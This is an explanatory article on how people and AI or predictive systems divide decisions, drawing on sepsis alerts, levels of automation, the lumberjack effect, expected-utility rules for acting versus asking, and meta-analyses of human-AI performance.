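# How people and AI systems share decisions: turn-taking, degree of agency and human sign-off

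## Describing how a person and an AI system share a task

Many AI systems produce a classification, a risk score or a forecast about a case, and a person, such as a nurse, driver, air traffic controller or software engineer, then uses it to finish the job. Researchers call this human-AI interaction, human-AI collaboration or human-AI teaming, among other names. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on industries where a failure can kill people or badly damage property or the environment. It found no agreed term, and some of the terms in use had several meanings. The plainest terms are "predictive system" for the software and "operator" for the person who works with it.

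Hospitals want to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early. At Duke University Hospital, a program called Sepsis Watch reads the records of emergency patients. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes its model, which estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours and updates the estimate every hour. The clinical team chose the nurses of the hospital's rapid response team to receive the alerts. Sendak and colleagues explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that experience with an earlier tool suggested frontline staff, already tired of alerts, might be the wrong people to receive them. Nurses also receive the alerts from COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated in two UC San Diego emergency departments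 for *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

Describing how a person and an AI system share a task requires knowing who judges first, who decides, who acts and who can stop the action. With a sepsis alert, the model usually judges first, though a triage nurse may well have formed a view of the patient before the score appears. The nurse who receives the alert decides whether it deserves a doctor's attention, and a physician decides on treatment. Staff, rather than the software, draw the blood and give the antibiotics. Either the nurse or the physician can stop the process by taking it no further.

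That answer covers only patients whose score is high enough to trigger an alert. If a system only sends alerts, a patient with a low score triggers none, and nobody reviews whether the low score is right. He depends on the staff's ordinary attention, as he would without the software.

### Alerts, approvals and the loop

An alert is a message the system sends when its score for a case passes a set threshold. A sign-off is a person's recorded confirmation or rejection of an alert or proposed action before it takes effect. An override is a decision by the operator that differs from the system's output. A nurse who dismisses an alert overrides the system, and so does a doctor who treats a patient for sepsis after the model scored the patient as low risk.

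*Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a hospital routine in which these hand-offs are unusually easy to see. A terminal at the nursing station calculates standard clinical scores using fixed rules, not machine learning, and raises an alarm when a patient meets one of its triggers. The nurse completes a first assessment within five minutes and notifies the team, whose core members should reach the bedside within fifteen. Staff must record when the alarm arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment and when the nurse notified the physician. A reviewer can later use these times to tell a five-minute assessment from a five-second one, which would not be possible if staff only ticked a box.

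A human is in the loop when nothing takes effect until a person has decided or approved, as with the sepsis nurse. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a driver whose car steers itself along a motorway. Many writers use these terms differently. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, apply "human-in-the-loop" to people who step in when the AI has low confidence in its output, which is closer to a rule for handing hard cases to a person. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, use it both for oversight of decisions and for people whose feedback helps to train the model. So a vendor who promises a human in the loop might mean that a person approves every action, or only the doubtful ones, or that somebody once corrected the training data.

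Describing who receives an alert leaves open how much the alert is worth. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A nurse looking at an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely this alert is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on the prevalence *p*, meaning how common the condition is among the patients the system scores:

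$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% screens 1,000 patients, 200 of whom will develop sepsis. That rate is realistic for some settings: by Duke's own definition, over 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis. The system flags 160 of the 200, along with 80 of the 800 who will not develop sepsis, so two in three alerts are correct. If the same model is used on a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it flags 8 of them and 99 others, so only about 7% of its alerts are correct.

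On the ward where most alerts are right, nurses are at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Bach and colleagues describe it as favouring recommendations from automated systems and ignoring those from other sources. On the ward where thirteen alerts in fourteen are wrong, a sensible nurse starts to discount all of them, including the correct ones.

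### The Partnership on AI framework

Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) has a much longer set of 36 questions about the collaboration, the situation, the AI system and the human. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, wrote the questions with members of an expert group of about 30 people. Individual contributors then answered them all for seven cases: virtual assistants, mental health chatbots, tutoring systems, communication aids for people with motor neuron disease, drawing tools, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and autonomous vehicles.

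Questions 8 to 11 bear most directly on how the work is shared. Question 8 is whether the collaboration happens once or repeats, and on what time scale. Question 9 separates concurrent work, in which person and system contribute during the same period, from turn-taking, in which one party finishes its contribution before the other begins. Questions 10 and 11 concern the degree of agency, or how much of the deciding and the acting belongs to the person and how much to the system. In question 10 the contributors name the party that contributes more to decisions and to actions. In question 11 they rate each party's agency as none, limited, moderate, high or full. (Engineers have their own numbered levels of automation for a similar purpose.)

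| Case | Time scale | Pattern | Who contributes more | Human agency | AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | Repeated, usually with a new query | Taking turns | Both | Full | Moderate |
| Drawing tool | Minutes per session | Taking turns | Either, depending on the interaction | Limited | Limited |
| MRI | Once per patient, repeated across patients | Concurrent | System only collects and analyses data | Full, "arguable" | No answer |
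| Autonomous vehicle | Probably daily | Concurrent | AI leads, human can intervene | Moderate | High |

The agency ratings are not comparable because question 11 uses one scale for both the freedom to quit and the share a party has in the result. The contributor on virtual assistants gave the user full agency because the user can shut the machine off or get rid of it. By that test, a person using a drawing tool also has full agency, since they can close the program at any time, yet the contributor on drawing tools rated both parties as limited. That rating makes sense if it concerns control over the picture. In Sketch-RNN and Magic Sketchpad, the user starts a sketch and then takes turns with a neural network, which sometimes adds strokes that take the drawing somewhere the user had not planned.

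The communication aid raises the same problem. A person with motor neuron disease can always ignore the suggested sentences and spell out a message letter by letter, which is a reason to say they have full agency. But spelling is so slow for them that, as the contributor concedes, the disability in some sense takes that agency away. Question 10 is also hard to answer. Stephen Hawking typed less than a tenth of the characters in his text, and word prediction supplied the rest. The machine therefore contributed more of the letters, although Hawking contributed more of the ideas.

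Partnership on AI intended the questions to provoke thought among people who design such systems, and it warned that two people might answer differently about the same case. Such differences are reasonable in a design workshop, but they make the ratings a poor basis for comparing deployments unless the raters first write down what the agency rating measures.

The MRI case concerns fastMRI, a project that Facebook and the NYU School of Medicine launched in 2018. A patient normally has to lie still in an MRI scanner for up to an hour. In fastMRI, the scanner collects only a fraction of the usual data, a neural network predicts the missing data and builds the image, and a doctor reads it. The contributor labels the interaction "concurrent" but adds that the system probably has to finish collecting and analyzing the data before the doctor can interpret the results, an order that the framework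 defines as turn-taking.

The label "concurrent" may be a mistake, but it could also be correct. Over a morning of appointments, the doctor can read one patient's images while the network works on the next patient's data, so both are busy the whole time. For any single patient, however, the doctor waits. The word "concurrent" is therefore ambiguous until someone states whether it describes one scan or one morning.

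How the sepsis alert divides the work also depends on the length of time considered. Its model updates every hour, and the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* mentions a second check that runs every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. The nurse and the software both work throughout a twelve-hour shift, but on a single alert the software finishes before the nurse begins. The self-driving car is different because even within a few seconds, the car steers while the person watches the road. For questions of safety, the most useful unit is probably the single decision, because waiting for the system or seeing its answer early can change what the person decides.

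The contributor's doubt also applies to the doctor's "full" agency in the MRI case. The doctor is free to decide what the image means, but the network has filled in part of the image. If the network leaves out a lesion, the doctor sees nothing to override. The case study lists missing something critical as a risk.

Classifying an interaction as turn-taking or concurrent work, even with a time scale attached, does not record who starts the exchange. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe three kinds of interaction that make this clear. In intermittent interaction, the user gives an explicit cue and the system responds, as with a voice assistant. In continuous interaction, the system draws on a steady stream of input that the user may not be giving deliberately, and the user can take or ignore what it offers. In proactive interaction, the system starts the exchange when a predefined change occurs.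 A sepsis alert and a voice assistant may take turns equally strictly, but only the alert, which is proactive, interrupts the nurse's other work.

### Agency, interaction and adaptation

In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) tried to reduce the many existing schemes to a small set of dimensions. They collected papers published since 2010, extracted 17 properties, and revised the list through interviews with nine researchers, ending with three headings.

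In this scheme, agency means who controls and is responsible for decisions: the human, the AI, or both at different moments. When both can take control, the allocation may be pre-determined or negotiated. It is pre-determined in a semi-autonomous car designed so that the human drives in the city and the AI drives on the highway. An example of negotiated agency is a tool in which six AI agents help an analyst sort documents into topics. At first the analyst leads and the agents only collect data. Once the agents have learned the analyst's preferences, they begin to make changes automatically.

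Interaction covers what the person and the system exchange. The system can guide the person more or less strongly. It orients her when it highlights ten patients worth reviewing, directs her when it also ranks them by risk, and prescribes when it recommends one treatment for one patient. The person's feedback to the system can be explicit, as when a nurse rejects an alert, or implicit, as when she leaves a series of alerts unopened.

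Adaptation describes who learns during the work and what they learn. The scheme has no option for "nobody" because Holter and El-Assady assume that a person always learns something from using a system. This assumption fits the sepsis ward, where a hospital can leave its model unchanged for a year while the nurses steadily revise how much weight they give its alerts. By the end of the year, the nurses and the model share the work differently.

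Holter and El-Assady also leave out time, although the researchers they interviewed repeatedly asked who assigns agency and when. They considered a time dimension but dropped it because the answers varied so much and depended so heavily on the task. But because timing varies with the task, anyone describing a particular system needs to record it. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes timing among the features a designer has to choose, with continuous, intermittent, turn-taking and interleaved exchanges as options.

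### Seven patterns of interaction

A different way to describe shared work is to write down the order of events. Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, did this for 105 experimental articles from 2013 to June 2023. They broke each interaction into small steps, such as "the AI predicts" or "the user requests", and found 131 distinct sequences. Seven patterns kept recurring (the counts overlap, because one sequence can contain several):

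- AI-first assistance, 67 sequences: the user sees the case and the system's prediction together, then makes the final decision.
- AI-follow assistance, 28: the user makes a preliminary judgement, then sees the prediction and can revise.
- Request-driven assistance, 25: the user has to ask before the system gives a solution or supporting information.
- Secondary assistance, 16: the system supplies information that bears on the decision without answering it, such as a risk value for someone choosing an investment.
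- User-guided adjustment, 9: the user changes the system's inputs or corrects its output, sometimes to improve the model later.
- Delegation, 9: the person or the system either keeps a decision or hands it to the other.
- AI-guided dialogue, 6: the system asks the user for information step by step and then gives its prediction.

A sepsis alert can be classed as AI-first or as secondary assistance, depending on the nurse's task. It is AI-first if she is judging whether the patient is heading for sepsis, because the alert provides an answer to that question. It is secondary assistance if she is deciding whether to call a doctor, because the alert is then only one input. Gomez and colleagues classed a comparable tool, which labelled pregnant patients as being at low or high risk of diabetes, as secondary assistance.

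Their list also includes another meaning of "concurrent". Some researchers call AI-first assistance the "concurrent paradigm" because the case and the prediction appear on the screen together. The system has already finished its work by then, so in Partnership on AI's terms this is turn-taking, with the system going first. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper uses "concurrent" to mean that information is shown at the same time or that the person and the system work at the same time.

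AI-first assistance appears in about half of all the sequences. It is also the most common pattern in healthcare, with 14 instances against 7 for secondary assistance and 4 for AI-follow. Gomez and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, because it is a straightforward way to show what happens when AI assistance is added to a task. However, the experimenter never sees what the user would have thought alone, so the influence of the prediction is hard to measure. AI-follow designs record the user's own judgement first, which probably explains why they are the second most common overall.

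These figures cover systems that researchers have tested, which may differ considerably from those installed in hospitals or banks. The only specialised database searched was medical, so the comparison between fields is rough. Most of the tasks used non-expert participants, and in 39 of the 105 articles the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of running a real model. Gomez and colleagues also left out robots and included only screen-based interfaces, so the counts exclude self-driving cars. They note that researchers have mostly studied turn-taking and have done far less work on settings where the user gives sustained input and the system can respond at any moment. Most of the experiments ended once the participant had decided, so participants did not face the consequences of their decisions.

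## Degree of agency: who decides and who acts

Partnership on AI's contributors rated human and AI agency with words such as "moderate" and "high" but did not agree on what the words measured. Four decades earlier, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had worked out a more exact scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build an underwater robot that did such work alone. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to gain some of the benefits of an autonomous machine without having to build one.

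### The ten levels

The original list of levels filled three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which the table below follows. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical example of each level for the same decision, whether to give an antibiotic to a patient who may have sepsis.

| Level | What the computer does | Antibiotic example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor works from the chart alone |
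| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every antibiotic the hospital stocks |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the two most suitable |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It places the order once the doctor agrees |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It places the order after ten minutes unless the doctor objects |
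| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It places the order and notifies the doctor |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The doctor has to look the order up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It notifies the doctor about some orders |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nobody on the ward has a say |

The biggest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6. At both levels the computer picks the action and the doctor can stop it. If the doctor reads and answers every proposal in time, patients get the same treatment at either level. If the doctor doesn't answer, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

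How much this matters depends on how often the system is right. In the earlier emergency department example, the model raises 240 alerts per 1,000 patients, and 160 are correct. Suppose every alert came with a proposed antibiotic order, and staff were too busy to answer 24 of the 240 orders, missing correct and incorrect ones equally often. If orders need approval, 16 patients who need the drug go without it until somebody notices. If orders go ahead unless staff veto them, those 16 get the drug promptly, but so do 8 patients who don't need it. On the ward where only 8 of 107 alerts are correct, the same one-in-ten rate would leave about 11 orders unanswered, and a veto rule would give roughly 10 patients a drug for a condition they were not developing.

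The length of the veto window matters too. In the 1978 wording, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but in the condensed list the person gets only a "restricted time". Ten minutes is plenty for a doctor at a desk but too short for one in the middle of a resuscitation. Johnson and colleagues also point out that the original breakdown of tasks has an entry for approving an action but none for stopping one, although level 6 depends on the person being able to do so. The breakdown therefore leaves out the work of watching the computer while doing other things, which a veto requires.

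In the terms introduced earlier, the human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. An AI agent that asks permission before running a command works at level 5. At level 7, the doctor hears about the order only after the computer has placed it. She can still cancel it, but only if a nurse has not yet given the drug.

Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to describe "a single elemental decisive step", in the words of their table's title. Later researchers applied them to whole systems, but even a simple system can have different levels for different decisions. A sepsis alert that outputs only a risk score is roughly level 4 for judging whether the patient is developing sepsis, because it gives one answer, and level 1 for choosing an antibiotic, because it gives none. A hospital that described the whole system as "level 4" would mislead a new doctor about what the software does.

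### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Designers can then decide separately how far to automate each stage.

A sepsis alert has roughly these levels of automation. Gathering is highly automated because the software pulls data from the patient's record without anyone requesting it, but a nurse often has to take the blood pressure and enter it. Analysis is close to fully automated, because the model turns the data into a probability and no person checks the calculation. The nurse and the doctor do most of the choosing, and staff do all of the acting.

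The alert threshold is harder to place because it seems to be part of the analysis but also determines which patients the nurse will examine first, which is a choice about what to do. A hospital could reasonably record it as a small amount of automation at the third stage.

With an infusion pump, the doctor gathers the information, makes the diagnosis and picks the dose, and the pump delivers the drug at the rate the doctor has set. The pump automates only the last stage, while the sepsis alert's automation is nearly all in the first two. Both might fall somewhere in the middle of a single scale, although they leave the doctor with almost opposite jobs.

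Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the choice of level of automation matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to look for sick patients by walking round the ward may now spend part of that time judging alerts. If the software goes down for a night, she has to go back to finding those patients herself, which she has been practising less.

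### What happens when the automation fails

The main evidence on how well people manage that return comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, treat it as a stand-in for the wider research on levels of automation.

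Onnasch and colleagues first had to decide what counts as more automation. They ranked a system higher if it had a higher level of automation within a stage or if its automation extended to a later stage. They gave fully manual work a rank of zero. They couldn't use this method to rank a system with a lot of automation at an early stage against one with a little at a late stage, so it wouldn't work for comparing the sepsis alert with the infusion pump. They didn't need this kind of comparison for any of the 18 experiments.

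They then calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each experiment and averaged the results. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with an increase in the thing measured, −1 means that every increase went with a decrease, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 found improvement, 3 no relation, 1 a decline |
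| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 found a decline |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 | 6 found less, 4 no relation, 2 more |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 found less, 4 no relation, 2 more |

Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is going on. Some experimenters measured it by asking questions during the task. For other experiments, Onnasch and colleagues inferred it from operators' mistakes, such as following bad advice. The workload result just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the other three results were significant.

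So with more automation, people did better while it worked and worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The averages show how consistently performance rose or fell but give little indication of how much. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could only rank the conditions by which differences were statistically significant.

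They also looked for where in the four stages the loss begins. Six of the experiments compared automation that only helped people understand a situation with automation that also helped choose the action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the danger grows sharply between the second stage and the third. They attribute this to people keeping better track of the situation when they choose actions themselves, which makes them readier to carry on alone.

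The correlation of −0.90 appears to rest on two of the six experiments, the only two whose individual results could average to that figure. Both came from a team that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The explanation is plausible and the direction of the correlation fits the wider set of results, but two experiments from one group are weak evidence for a general rule about where to stop automating.

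If the rule holds, a sepsis score is on the safer side of the line and a recommended antibiotic is not. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and acting wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. But each step up in automation seemed to add some risk, so they found no safe middle level and rejected the popular advice that medium automation is best.

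These results are also hard to apply to predictive systems, because in the breakdown experiments the automation stopped completely and the operator had to take over. A sepsis model can fail that way if the server crashes, and the staff would probably notice. It can also fail by giving a low score to a patient who is getting worse, and then nothing on the screen changes. The −0.34 for breakdowns does not measure how people cope with an error they have no reason to suspect.

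Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results apply to skilled professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and in two of those the participants weren't doing their normal job. Among the four, airline pilots did better with more automation, military personnel steering simulated drones did worse, and the other two experiments found no relation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

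They also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. Routine performance did not change with the level of automation, but situation awareness improved as automation increased, the reverse of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the effect, responded to a later paper by the same two critics. They objected that the critics' experiment had too little statistical power, among other problems. The critics remained sceptical in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

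Both sides have a point, because the disputed experiments contain so little data on professionals facing a breakdown. One experiment with air traffic controllers is not enough to show that experts are immune, nor can experiments with students show that they are vulnerable. A hospital that automates the choice of treatment should therefore test how its own staff perform with the software switched off.

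### The dispute over levels

Some critics reject levels altogether because a single scale, with the person in charge at one end and the computer at the other, implies that any agency the computer gains, the person must lose. The sepsis alert is a counterexample. Before the hospital installed it, nobody calculated every patient's risk once an hour. The software does that now, and the nurse and the doctor still make every decision they made before, with more information.

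In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The task force argued that the levels focus attention on the machine rather than on how the machine and its operator work together.

Johnson and colleagues had made a similar case the year before. They separate two meanings of autonomy. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, as when a robot vacuum cleans a room by itself. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A computer at level 6 might be able to do every part of a task but do it only when a person asks. It is then fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, and a rating of "six out of ten" doesn't describe either property.

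The level also changes with the definition of the task. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They failed the race, and one might call them semi-autonomous. If the task had been to follow an empty road, the same cars would have been fully autonomous. The successful cars, for their part, could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. (Carmakers still use numbered levels for driving automation.)

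They also object that a higher level doesn't always mean more power for the computer. Listing options is a lower level than selecting one, but if the computer filters the list and the person has no other way to learn the options, the computer has already made much of the decision. The sepsis alert filters in the same way, since it leaves out every patient who scores below the threshold.

Johnson and colleagues recommend that designers start with interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other at each step. Some needs are hard constraints. A nurse cannot assess an alert that doesn't identify the patient, and the model cannot use a blood pressure that nobody has entered. Other needs are soft, which means that meeting them helps the work but isn't essential to it. The nurse would probably assess an alert faster if it showed that the score had jumped after a new blood test. Johnson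 and colleagues suggest that supporting soft needs separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation, without measurements.

Airlines reached a similar view through experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on carriers that had begun with rigid definitions of automation levels for their pilots, which several later dropped. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the combinations don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. Engineers who automate oil drilling seem to have had similar doubts about the levels. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop asked whether anyone found them useful, nobody said yes.

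These are good reasons not to sum up a whole system in one number, but weaker reasons to stop recording levels for individual decisions, because levels describe authority and a list of dependencies may not. Two hospitals could use the same sepsis model with the same data and on-screen explanations, but in one the software orders antibiotics if the doctor approves, while in the other it orders them unless she objects. The dependencies between staff and software would be nearly the same in both hospitals, yet a doctor who moved from one to the other without learning about the difference could harm a patient. Johnson and colleagues' own worked example of their method still includes a step in which the human approves the action.

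Describing authority more precisely also weakens the fixed-sum objection. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) distinguishes initiative (who starts the task), control (who oversees it) and the final decision. It cites earlier research in which people liked to hand over the initiative on unfamiliar tasks while keeping control and the final decision. With a sepsis alert, the software takes the initiative, the nurse controls what happens next, and the doctor decides on treatment. The software could take more initiative, for instance by checking patients every five minutes, without reducing the doctor's authority.

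### When to act, ask or do nothing

A system set to level 5 asks for approval every time, whether its confidence is 30% or 99%. Afroogh and colleagues would vary the AI's role with the risk and complexity of the task, letting it do simple, low-risk work alone and adding human oversight as the risk rises. That still treats all cases of the same task alike. In 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed a way to choose case by case, in a paper that Holter and El-Assady credit with principles for distributing agency between people and software. The system compares the expected utility of doing nothing, asking and acting, and picks the option with the highest. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

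Let *p* be the probability that the action the system has in mind is the right one. Suppose that a right action is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 40, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking the operator costs 2 points, for the time and the interruption. If the system acts without asking, the expected utility is

$$10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than 0.80, so if the system has nobody to ask, it should act above that threshold and otherwise do nothing.

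Now add an operator who always answers correctly. She approves the action when it is right, which earns 10, and rejects it when it is wrong, which earns 0. Either way the system pays 2 for asking:

$$10p - 2$$

Asking beats doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 is above zero, which means *p* is above 0.20. It beats acting when 10*p* − 2 is greater than 50*p* − 40, which means *p* is below 0.95. The system should therefore ask when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.95. At the upper limit, the operator prevents a 40-point mistake one time in twenty, which saves 2 points on average and exactly offsets the 2 points deducted for asking her.

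Real operators make mistakes. Suppose this one is right 90% of the time, so that she approves 90% of right actions and also lets through 10% of wrong ones. The expected utility of asking becomes

$$0.9 \times 10p - 0.1 \times 40(1-p) - 2 = 13p - 6$$

Asking now is better than doing nothing only when the probability is above 6/13 (about 0.46), and better than acting only when the probability is below 34/37 (about 0.92). The table shows the value of the three options at several probabilities, with doing nothing always worth 0.

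| Probability that the action is right | Act | Ask, operator always right | Ask, operator 90% right | Best choice with each operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35.0 | −1.0 | −4.7 | Nothing / nothing |
| 0.30 | −25.0 | 1.0 | −2.1 | Ask / nothing |
| 0.60 | −10.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | Ask / ask |
| 0.85 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.1 | Ask / ask |
| 0.93 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.1 | Ask / act |
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 | Act / act |

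If the operator makes errors 10% of the time, the upper limit moves slightly and the lower limit moves a lot. When the system is probably wrong, most of the proposals she sees are bad, and each bad one she approves loses many points. At a probability of 0.30, the right actions she approves gain 2.7 points on average and the wrong ones lose 2.8, so asking her would lose points even if none were deducted for her time.

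As the operator gets less reliable, the range of confidence in which the system should ask her shrinks. With these payoffs, it disappears when she is right 62.5% of the time. If she is right less often than that, the system does better in theory by acting when it is more than 80% confident and otherwise doing nothing.

An operator who approves everything stops no wrong actions, so asking her gives the same result as acting without asking, minus the 2 points. A hospital that required approval from a doctor who always clicked "yes" would be paying for her time but getting a level 7 system.

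The rule also helps with the choice between approval and veto. Suppose the operator is always right when she answers but sometimes doesn't answer in time. The two arrangements differ only when she is silent. Silence is then worth 0 under approval and 50*p* − 40 under veto. Veto is therefore better only when *p* is above 0.80, the same point at which the system should act if it has nobody to ask. (This assumes that silence tells the system nothing. If doctors tend to go quiet when they are unsure, the threshold should be higher.)

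By these figures, the emergency department should use approval, since only two in three of its alerts are correct, and the ward where 7% are correct shouldn't raise alerts at all. But 10 points is far too low a value for treating sepsis early, because a right action's value is its advantage over doing nothing, and doing nothing may let the patient die. If a right action is worth 100 points and the other numbers stay the same, asking is worthwhile from a probability of 0.02 with the perfect operator and about 0.06 with the one who is right 90% of the time, so the ward's alerts just qualify. The threshold for a veto drops from 0.80 to about 0.29, so the emergency department would do better to treat silence as consent.

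The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the cases scored at 0.70 turn out to be sepsis. It also assumes the operator's accuracy is fixed, although a nurse who has answered forty false alarms since midnight may judge the next alert less carefully than the first. The payoffs are even harder to specify. According to Turchi and colleagues, methods based on utility work well in domains with clear objectives and trade-offs that people can quantify. Clinicians may well disagree about how many needless courses of antibiotics are worth one case of sepsis caught early, but any alert threshold they set implicitly fixes that number.

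## When a person improves on the system's judgement

The rule for choosing between acting and asking needs a figure for the operator's accuracy. The worked example used 90% for both right and wrong proposals, but an operator may be much better at accepting right ones than at catching wrong ones. A hospital that pairs a doctor with a model therefore can't assume the pair will do better than either alone.

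*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation from human-AI synergy. A person and an AI system show human augmentation if together they do better than the person alone. They show human-AI synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, if together they do better than either one alone.

One experiment in their review, on spotting fake hotel reviews, shows how much the two tests can differ. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and the system was right 73% of the time. People who saw the system's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but a website that wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better using the system alone.

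Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor will make the decision regardless, the hospital wants to know whether the software improves the doctor's decisions. If the hospital is considering whether to require a doctor's approval at all, it also needs to know whether a doctor's involvement leads to better decisions than using the software alone.

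### What the experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the system alone and the pair. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

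Against the person alone, the pair came out ahead, with a *g* of +0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone. Against the better of the two, the pair came out behind:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, choosing from a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, producing open-ended content | +0.19 |
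| Person better than the system | +0.46 |
| System better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something usually includes routine parts that a system can do well, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the system each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

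To explain the gap between the last two rows, they suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. The team behind the hotel experiment repeated it with photographs of birds, again using a system that was right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the system were right 90% of the time. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the system's 27 errors in every 100 photographs, even if they never rejected a right prediction.

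The −0.23 may slightly overstate the loss. Even if a person and a system are equally good, one will score higher by chance in each experiment, and the pair is then compared with that higher score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that the loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022–23.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers and found a *g* of +0.53 for a person working with AI compared with the person alone. Only 171 of those effects included a result for the AI alone, and among these the pair did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. The remaining effects, more than nine in ten, can't show whether the person added anything to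 what the AI would have done.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and call this a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The result seems fairly robust to outliers, since removing them shrank the loss to 0.20 but didn't reverse it.

However, the newer experiments did not clearly replicate the most encouraging result from 2024. Pairs beat the person alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Pairs did better on both tests when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments had fixed such a division in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the possible benefit of dividing the work as an idea to test in future experiments, because the studies that did so may also have differed in other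 ways.

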